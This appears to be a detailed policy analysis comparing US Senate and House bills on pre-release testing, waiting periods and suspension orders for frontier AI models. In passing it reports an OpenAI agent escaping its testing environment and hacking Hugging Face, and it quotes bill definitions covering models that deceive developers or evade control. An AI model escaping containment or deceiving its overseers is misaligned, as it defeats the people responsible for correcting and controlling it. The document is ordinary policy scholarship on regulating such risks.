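No state official in California, New York or Illinois can yet hold back the release of a frontier model, and no federal AI law gives federal officials that power either. Since December 2024, senators have drafted four bills that would require federal testing of frontier models after training and before release. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. One lapsed when its Congress ended in January 2025, and the others will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

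The bills differ most in what happens when a model does badly in testing. Only the oldest bill clearly lets officials refuse to allow the model's release. If a law requires only that developers submit a model to testing, they can release it afterwards however badly it performed.

### The 2024 bill: a review that could end in refusal

Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024 with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, headed by an Under Secretary of Commerce whom the president would appoint with the Senate's consent.

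The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and accessible to users in the United States, wherever the developer was based. The models also had to be general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The office could have required developers to test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but no others. A model's tendency to evade human control would have been covered only if it created one of those risks.

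The office would have designed a standard test to measure how much a model increased a person's ability to create a threat, compared with what that person could do without any covered frontier model. The developer would then have run the test itself (FedScoop called it a "take-home test") and sent the results to the office with notice of the planned release. The Under Secretary could have opened a review and demanded more material, and would have had up to 90 days after accepting the notice to finish the review.

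If the review found "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the Under Secretary could have prohibited the release. The developer had a right to an explanation, but the prohibition had no end date. To lift it, the developer could have improved its safeguards and asked for another review, or asked the Commerce Secretary to change the decision. Officials had another 90 days to decide under each route, so a developer that lost the original review and then tried both in turn might have waited about nine months for a final answer. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to the AI Security Institute, so a prohibition could have outlasted a closed model's lead over them.

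S. 5616 did not provide for an appeal to a court. The developer could probably have sought judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, but judges seldom reconsider an agency's scientific judgments.

The office could have fined a company up to $1 million a day for any breach, and anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have faced up to ten years in prison. The Attorney General could also have asked a federal court for an order enforcing the Act.

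The bill forbade the release of a model that the Under Secretary had prohibited, but did not expressly forbid release while a review was under way. A developer could arguably have submitted its results and released the model the next day. The office might still have stopped a closed model later, because the bill counted "providing access" as deployment, but it could not have recovered published weights. The Commerce Secretary could probably have closed this gap by using an optional power to set timelines by regulation.

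S. 5616 is closer to a veto power than to a pre-release approval rule, because the developer would need no further permission if the office did nothing for 90 days or never opened a review.

The bill made stronger provision for staffing than most. It authorised $50 million, five times the current budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre, although Congress would still have had to provide the money. The office could have hired up to 50 employees outside the normal federal pay scales, and eight agencies would have had to lend it staff for at least a year. Owners of large data centres would have had to report them to the office. The reporting threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that rate, a training run would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. Real runs are slower, but the office could have used the register to identify where such runs might take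 place.

### The 2025 bill: compulsory testing with no veto

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. The bill would put the Energy Department in charge of testing, as its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and already handle classified work. Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to start a programme to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

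Developers of these models would have to take part and hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include source code, training data, weights and details of the model's design. Nobody could release a covered model, open or closed, without meeting both duties. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

The bill treats a company as a developer, and so requires it to take part, once it takes steps to begin a training run. The department could therefore demand the weights of a model that the company used only internally, and fine the company for refusing. The ban on release applies only when the developer gives access to someone outside the company.

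The programme would give a developer whose model did badly a formal report on the risks and suggest ways to contain the model, but the developer could ignore the suggestions. S. 2938 sets no pass mark and lets no official refuse a release because of the test results, so the developer could still release the model straight after testing.

It is less clear how long the testing would delay a launch, because the bill contains no waiting period and no deadline for finishing the tests. A developer could argue that it complies by joining the programme and answering requests, and so may launch while the tests continue. The department could argue that a developer hasn't complied while any request is unanswered. If a court agreed with the department, an Energy Secretary could delay a model by asking for more material, with no criteria, time limit or appeal. That would be worse for a developer than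 an explicit veto.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, notes that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight and no new funding. The post still calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the compulsory disclosure and the fines, and predicts that active regulation would follow. The bill's text supports this prediction, since it would require the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress within 360 days, covering licensing requirements and the monitoring of computing hardware. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

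The bill's definitions suit research better than enforcement. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope, which would cover many ordinary software faults. This breadth does little harm while results are only reported. If a later Congress kept the definition and added a power to refuse release, officials could block almost any system.

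In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, an entry on a bill-tracking site, showed no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, copied the bill's main provisions almost word for word into a much larger 2026 draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*, whose initials spell TRUMP AMERICA AI. Her draft also deals with child safety, copyright and liability. One liability clause treats a product as defective if it breaks an applicable safety statute. A developer that skipped the tests might therefore face claims from people its model had harmed, on top of the daily fine.

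### Weights to the NSA 21 days before release

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, S. 5061, on 21 July 2026. The bill would require a company to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Access means the weights and all the software needed to run the model.

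The bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, economic security or public health. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop tests to decide which capabilities count. Five federal bodies would choose some of the board's members, and the Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including people who work for AI developers. These experts could not take part in votes that directly benefited their employers.

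A small, cheap model could fall under this definition, which addresses Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. But a company would have to decide whether its model was covered before the government had seen it, and would have little guidance until the board published its tests.

After testing, the NSA would send the company "voluntary security guidance". *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, calls the arrangement "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The firm notes that a release would not depend on the NSA finishing its work. The bill has no rule for tests that overrun the 21 days and no process for settling disagreements about the results.

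During this time, the NSA would have to run a secure test bed where operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that write their software, could also test how a new model affected their systems before its public release.

Under the penalty clause, a company that failed to give access would pay at least $100,000 for each day that a model "controlled by that person" stayed available without the NSA's guidance. The publisher of an open-weight model might argue that it no longer controls the copies, so the daily penalties stopped soon after the release.

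Before suing, the Attorney General would also have to give the company seven days to fix the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A company with a closed model could release it without notice, wait for the Attorney General's letter, withdraw the model in time and pay nothing. The publisher of an open-weight model could not do this, because it cannot withdraw the model. The two clauses conflict for open models, and a court would have to decide how to apply them.

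Policy Soup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design* lists the bill as being in the Senate Commerce Committee, and AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* shows no cosponsors for it. King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

### The 45-day bill of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Warner proposed a simpler bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, supported by Senators Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main terms. An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for frontier developers. Developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would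 also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

The wait is more than twice as long as in Warner's July bill, and a civilian board replaces the intelligence agency. The larger change is that the board's standards would be legally binding, unlike the NSA's guidance. Roll Call's summary does not specify the board's enforcement powers, so it is unclear whether the board could stop a release for breaking a standard. A duty to give access 45 days in advance would not by itself give the board that power.

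| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) | S. 5061 (July 2026) | 45-day bill (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Review office in the Commerce Department | Energy Department | National Security Agency | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with US users | More than 10²⁶ training operations | High performance at dangerous tasks | A new frontier model |
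| What the developer hands over | Results of a government-designed test, and more on request | Code, data, weights and design details on request | Weights and software, 21 days before release | Access to the model, 45 days before release |
| Can officials refuse? | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison for defying a prohibition | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day | Unclear |

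### What a waiting period can achieve

A delay has some value even if officials can't extend it. If testers find a flaw in the safeguards, the developer may well fix it, since few companies want to launch a product that the government has just shown to be dangerous. The government can also warn others and use any powers it has under other laws.

The benefit of a waiting period depends heavily on the kind of danger. If a new model is good at finding holes in software, three weeks of early access could let power companies and banks patch their systems before criminals have the same tool. Warner's test bed for infrastructure operators would serve this purpose without requiring a veto. If tests show that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, a wait of 21 or 45 days gives the public almost no protection unless the developer chooses to act on the warning, because human vulnerability to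 disease can't be patched like software. The case for a power to refuse release is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

The harm to developers from waiting is easy to exaggerate. A developer could run its own final tests during the same weeks, and a rule that delayed every American developer for the same period would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged. But a foreign developer, such as a Chinese company that publishes model weights from abroad, might ignore the rule, and an American court would struggle to collect the fine.

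Waiting periods can also discourage developers from fixing safety problems. A developer that retrains its model on day 20 to remove a dangerous ability arguably has a new model and must start the waiting period again. S. 5061 contains no exception for safety fixes. A sensible rule would let the original waiting period continue if the only changes since the tests made the model safer, though someone would have to verify that claim.

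S. 5616 would have set a waiting period, after which a model could be released if the office had not responded. Under that rule, a regulator with too few testers would let dangerous models through, whereas under pre-release approval it would hold up safe ones.

None of these release conditions would have applied to the summer's escapes from testing environments, because S. 5616 and S. 2938 define deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, and S. 5061 applies only when a model enters commerce. A coalition letter dated 16 September to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked for more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally". Of the bills with published texts, only S. 2938 gives officials a clear way to inspect a company before it is ready to launch a model, but they could not intervene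 at that stage.

### The comparison with drug approval

Supporters of a power to refuse release often cite the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale in the United States. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the agency, and Carson Ezell tested this comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a set of minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. By this definition, S. 2938 requires the experiments but not the licence. S. 5616 comes closest to having both. As in drug regulation, companies would run the tests themselves and send the government their data.

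The FDA's history includes a design much like Romney's. After a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress passed a law in 1938 requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could generally start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress required companies to get the agency's approval before selling a new drug and to prove that the drug worked.

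Under S. 5616, an Under Secretary could have used Kelsey's method, because the 90 days began when the office accepted the developer's notice. The method worked for thalidomide because Kelsey was stubborn and turned out to be right. A less scrupulous official could use it to punish a company that had annoyed the White House.

Carpenter and Ezell found several problems with the comparison. One is that an AI product is hard to define. A pill has a fixed formula and dose, whereas developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and let customers adapt them. S. 5616 had this problem because it counted anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer, with no minimum size. If a company published the weights of a model above the threshold, a student who fine-tuned it and shared the result would have had to run the government's test and notify the office. SB 1047 avoided this by covering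 only expensive fine-tuning.

They also stress that the harms are deeply uncertain. Researchers can count how many patients fall ill in a drug trial, but not catastrophes that have never happened. Romney's baseline was a reasonable response because it compared people with the model to people without it, like a control group in a trial. Its flaw was that it assumed a person with no covered frontier model at all, so a new model would have looked just as dangerous if three rivals with the same abilities were already on the market. Refusing it would then have achieved very little. This problem matters less when the FDA accepts trials against a placebo, because approving one more drug does no harm if patients already have others. For AI, the office would have needed to ask how much danger the new model added beyond that of the models already available.

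Two further problems on their list are risks that can spread from one user or system to others, and the number of separate parties who build, adapt and run a model. Unlike a bad drug, which mostly harms the people who take it, a model can harm people who have never heard of it. This strengthens the argument for testing a model before release but makes the testing harder, since a test of the model alone may miss what happens after someone connects it to a bank or a laboratory.

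Carpenter and Ezell thought that experience with other AI rules and better evaluation methods could overcome some of the difficulties with requiring approval. S. 2938 has a similar purpose. It would make tests compulsory for seven years and use the results to inform a permanent system. Its weakness is that a model released during those years might do the damage that the permanent system would be meant to prevent.

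The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, drew a more favourable lesson in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), arguing that the FDA has the most leverage over a company before a product reaches the market. History supports this, since the 1962 law did much to make large controlled drug trials routine. An approval rule might likewise produce better tests of AI models, because developers would need them to sell their models. The counterargument is that medical researchers already knew how to run a controlled trial in 1962, while researchers still disagree about how to show that an AI model is safe.

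Under American law, the publisher of a model's weights might claim that they are protected speech, a difficulty that drug regulators rarely face. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected speech and that the government could not require a licence to export it under the rules of the time. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it with a final ruling. If judges treated weights as speech, they would probably look to *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court allowed film censorship boards to hold back a film only if they acted quickly, carried the burden of proof and got a prompt decision from a court. S. 5616 would not have satisfied that test, because it sent the developer to the Commerce Secretary instead of a court.

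### Cruz's objection and the White House accord

On the day he presented the 45-day bill, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the committee stage and the recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call, he said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while the US is competing with China.

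The complaint about haste had some merit, since the bill did not yet have a number or a hearing. But the Senate had sent the Hawley and Blumenthal bill to the same committee exactly a year before, which weakened the complaint. Cruz's argument about authority had unexpected support from a letter that Warner and four other Democrats had sent the administration in August about its handling of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The press release, Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight Of New Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), called the administration's oversight "unpredictable" and its standards "opaque". Warner proposed putting the process into law. But a board inside the Commerce Department would still work under a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss, and a statute can set deadlines and criteria more easily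 than it can make officials apply them fairly.

Support for compulsory testing came from both parties. Hawley, a Republican, argued for it on national security grounds in the Washington Post the same day. Schatz, a Democrat, asked on the Senate floor whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves if doing so lowered their share price.

President Trump was meanwhile having lunch with the heads of several of those companies. That afternoon the White House released the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*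 (2026) described it as a set of voluntary standards. When asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump said "Because they're outstanding people."

The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The coalition letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation had published 13 days earlier also demanded independent audits, but its signatories wanted them to be compulsory and wanted the government to set the standards. A company that signed the accord and then skipped its audit would break a promise to the president but not the law, and it would not have to give anyone 21 or 45 days' notice.

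Supporters of the bills may benefit most from the accord's admission, quoted by Roll Call, that lawmakers could one day have good reason to make the companies' commitments binding. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was also at the lunch, promised further deliberation but did not commit to a bill. Schatz told reporters that Congress should take up the issue in the short session after the November elections, or sooner if AI caused a catastrophe.

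## The FRONTIER Act: suspension orders by the US Commerce Secretary

The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one still in development. Developers could otherwise release models when they chose, whereas the Senate bills would make them hand over a model or its test results before release.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which the two had released in June (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published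 a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service). Congress had not passed any version by early December 2026, and H.R. 9925 will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Three tiers of developer

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* puts the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later substantial modification. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on financial figures for the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

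| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model, report safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed assessor |

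A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that has spent many billions of dollars but has almost no revenue would therefore stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a safety framework or let in an assessor. The emergency power would still apply because it covers every frontier developer.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could extend the Act to cover them.

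Large developers would have to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, and disclose their main owners. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a registration, and the penalty for operating without registering is $10,000 a day, or less than $4 million a year. Registration would therefore do more to help the government identify developers working at this scale than to restrain them.

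### Catastrophic risks and incident reports

The bill sets the scale of a catastrophic risk where California's SB 53 does, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
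- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form, but only if the source is not a foundation model. A developer therefore could not excuse its chatbot by showing that a rival's gives the same dangerous advice. S. 5616 had the same drawback.

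An "imminent catastrophic risk", the trigger for the emergency power, is "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe it had happened. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Four kinds of event qualify: someone accessing, changing or stealing a model's weights without authorisation; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model; and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception that testers set out to provoke is exempt. According to the post, three of the four require no harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency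 within 24 hours.

The OpenAI agent's escape from its testing environment in the summer would probably have counted as a loss of control. The bill does not define the phrase but, unlike SB 53, does not limit it to cases of death or injury.

Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

### Licensed assessors

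Very large developers would have to hire an IVO, a private assessor like those in California's SB 813 but licensed by the Under Secretary. Applicants for a licence would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods they will use. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

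The IVO judges whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a one in ten chance of contributing to an attack that does $20 billion of damage. The expected loss is $2 billion, so the model passes, even if a safeguard costing $10 million would have removed most of the danger. Under negligence law, the company would normally be expected to pay for that safeguard. The bill's standard therefore requires less protection for more useful models, and the most capable models are likely to be both the most useful and the most dangerous.

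An IVO would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would assess internal use as well as release. It would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it plans to respond, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have to send a further report within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

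The July bill does not expressly require the developer to make the corrections that the IVO recommends. A developer could have to pay up to $1 million a day for withholding documents or skipping a report, but might face no penalty for making none of the corrections if it answered every letter on time.

The IVO's only stronger option is to refer a model to the Commerce Secretary, which it must do within 72 hours if it determines that the model falls short of the standard "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary can act without a referral and does not have to act on one. The IVO would have no duty to refer a model if it thought the benefits outweighed even an imminent danger. The Secretary could still suspend that model, because the Secretary's own test does not mention benefits.

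The developer would choose its own IVO, and presumably pay it. Auditors and credit-rating agencies have long worked under the same arrangement, and both have approved companies or securities that later collapsed. To limit this problem, the bill has rules on conflicts of interest and requires a yearly report to Congress on whether the assessors are still independent. Trahan's November revision would address the problem more directly by having the government assign the evaluators, so they would no longer lose a client by reporting unfavorable findings.

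The July bill would also make a licensed IVO almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take on this work if missing one danger could bankrupt them. But with this protection, an IVO that did the job carelessly would risk only its licence and its reputation.

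These assessments would take time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after the first suitable IVO got its licence. The emergency power, by contrast, would be available from the day the bill became law.

### From a preliminary determination to a final order

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary could, for example, forbid a developer to publish a model's weights but leave its app running, or limit access to certain customers.

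The Secretary first makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement or a technical assessment. The Secretary must then give the developer notice, some form of hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it. In that case, the Secretary must explain the decision in writing and give the developer a prompt chance to fix the problem afterwards.

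If the developer of an open-weight model disagreed with the Secretary, notice could give it time to publish the weights before an order took effect. The bill sets no length for the notice period, and an order binds the developer only once the government has served it. After publication, the order could prevent little. An official who feared this outcome would have a strong reason to use the exception.

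The first order is provisional and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary cannot issue a second one against the same conduct unless the facts are materially different, which prevents a series of short orders from becoming a permanent ban.

To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order requires a full written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Commerce Department has published methods for judging the danger, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. But the bill does not require the department to publish any methods, so a Secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing any.

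A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for an expedited hearing. If it asked on the last day, a decision would be due by 10 April. The Secretary would then have only a few days to issue a final order before the provisional order lapsed on 15 April. The final order could run until mid-July, so the two orders together could last about four and a half months. By then, open-weight models might already have many of the capabilities that had made the suspended model dangerous.

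Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind the order once the developer meets those conditions or the imminent risk has passed. A developer can also apply for rescission at any time and get an answer within 14 days.

An order would cover modified versions of the model, such as fine-tuned or compressed ones, and any later model trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by renaming the model. It would bind the company, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. Someone unconnected to the company who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

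### Hearings, courts and penalties

At the expedited hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase, but federal procurement rules use it for suspending contractors, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. This standard is close to the one in Canada's AIDA and much lower than proof that a catastrophe is likely.

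If the Secretary did not answer the hearing request within the 30 days allowed, the suspension would not continue by default. The provisional order would still expire, and the Secretary could not issue a final order before answering the request.

No court could review a provisional order on its merits until a final order replaced it, except to hear a claim that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. Once there was a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, the only court with jurisdiction, and then appeal to the District of Columbia Circuit. The order would stay in force unless the district court suspended it, and the court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The court would have to set a timetable within ten days of the lawsuit but would have no deadline for its ruling, so a 90-day order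 could expire before the court ruled.

A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before any judge considered whether the Secretary was right. If courts treated model weights as speech, that delay would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman v. Maryland*, which required a prompt judicial decision in film censorship cases.

The Secretary would have to send every order to four congressional committees within three days and report to them twice a year on the use of the power. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders, with sensitive passages removed, but not provisional ones. Customers might therefore lose access to a model for weeks without an official explanation.

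The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million for each violation, and every day counts as a new violation. Over the 45 days of a provisional order that comes to at most $450 million, which a very large developer could probably afford. Defiance is less attractive because a judge who finds a violation must also order the developer to comply, without the usual inquiry into whether the harm would be irreparable. In addition, anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

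### The only federal route

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Other statutes would not authorise such a restriction unless they expressly referred to section 8. Any action taken outside the section would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask the Washington court to block it.

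The clause seems aimed at informal pressure, such as the administration's request that OpenAI limit access to GPT-5.6. A developer may be reluctant to refuse a government that is also its customer. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which is broad enough to include some requests. It would let the developer challenge such actions in court.

Officials could try to avoid the clause by giving another reason for their request. The clause would not cover a request to keep a model from foreign customers, or to delay its release because of a danger that was serious but not imminent. A developer would then have to persuade a judge that the stated reason was a pretext.

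A president might also claim constitutional authority to act despite the clause. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Justice Jackson's influential opinion held that presidential power is weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress, and the clause would make that will clear.

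The drawback is that nobody else in the federal government could intervene if the Secretary refused to act. If the NSA or the Energy Department had evidence of an imminent catastrophe, it could only pass the evidence to the Commerce Department.

### Whether "imminent" comes too late

*Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government could see a lot but "still only act on large events". A regulator that must wait for an imminent catastrophe may learn of many smaller failures, such as stolen weights or a deceptive model, and be able to respond only by asking for more reports.

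Under the FRONTIER Act, the risk must be present or impending, but the harm need only be foreseeable. This is a broader test than AIDA's, which required the harm itself to be imminent. If a developer's tests showed that its model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and the company planned to release it the following week, the Secretary could argue that the risk was already impending. The power also covers development and internal use, so the Secretary could act while the model was still inside the company.

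A court might not accept so wide a reading. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a law's definition of "chemical weapon" seemed to cover irritant chemicals that a woman had put on her rival's door handle. The Supreme Court read the definition more narrowly, relying partly on the ordinary meaning of the term. A developer could likewise argue that "imminent" must limit which risks count, since otherwise any model with a dangerous ability would present an imminent catastrophic risk for as long as it existed.

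That argument has some force. Simply lowering the threshold would create a general power over releases that still used emergency procedures, with no technical assessment at first, perhaps no notice, and no judicial review for 45 days. Those shortcuts are easier to defend when lives are at immediate risk. A second, slower power with fuller safeguards would be better for dangers that are serious but not urgent. Trahan's November revision takes this approach by adding corrective orders, which would fill the gap between ignored advice from an IVO and a suspension.

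The Secretary also needs to learn of a risk in time to act on it. The July bill requires no notice before a launch, and a developer may publish its report on a new model at the same time as the model. A very large developer would have an IVO inside the company that could give a warning before release. Smaller developers would not, and some of them might publish open weights, in which case an order issued even a day later would be useless. A waiting period like those in Senator Warner's bills would give the Secretary time to issue an order before release.

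Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and an original cosponsor, sought to add language on keeping models contained after the OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. He also pressed for a committee vote in September. A duty to contain models would address the danger earlier because it would apply at all times, without anyone having to prove an emergency first.

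*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI commentary for risk managers, argues that authorising a shutdown in law achieves little if nobody knows what evidence is enough to justify one or has tested the shutdown procedure. The FRONTIER Act is open to this criticism because it does not require published methods or make developers rehearse a suspension.

### How much power one secretary should have

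The opposite objection is that the bill gives a single politician too much power. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill explicitly lets the Secretary act against that official's advice. The Secretary would also issue the order, choose the officer who conducts the hearing, decide the result and rule on any request to lift the order. The president can dismiss the Secretary at any time, so a company that had quarrelled with the White House could reasonably fear that its next model would be suspended. Senator Cruz made a similar complaint about the Commerce Department's role in Warner's 45-day bill.

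The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated this. The government bears the burden of proof, orders expire unless the Secretary makes a new finding, and Congress receives the reasoning within three days. AIDA's original stop order had none of these protections. The exclusivity clause also helps, because a company under political pressure is safer with a written procedure than with private phone calls.

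These limits work better against a careless Secretary than a determined one. Judges reviewing a final order would mostly check whether the Secretary had followed the procedure and given sensible reasons, and would tend to defer on technical questions. A provisional order alone could ruin a company's product launch, whatever happened afterwards. But an emergency order has to come from somebody who can decide within hours, and a bipartisan board might not reach a decision before a model had copied itself to other servers. The need for speed is a good reason to let one person make the first decision, but a weaker reason to let the same person hear the challenge to it.

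The Secretary could also do too little. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, so the Secretary may hesitate to halt one of the country's most valuable products, as Canada's industry minister might have done. If the Secretary did not act, there would be no other federal way to stop the product, because Section 8 closes every other route.

The November revision would create an Office of AI Security led by a Senate-confirmed official. Senators could reject an unqualified nominee, and an office with its own staff could produce written advice that a Secretary would find embarrassing to ignore. The official would still not be independent, because presidents can normally dismiss such officials at will.

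### State law: from a ceiling to a floor

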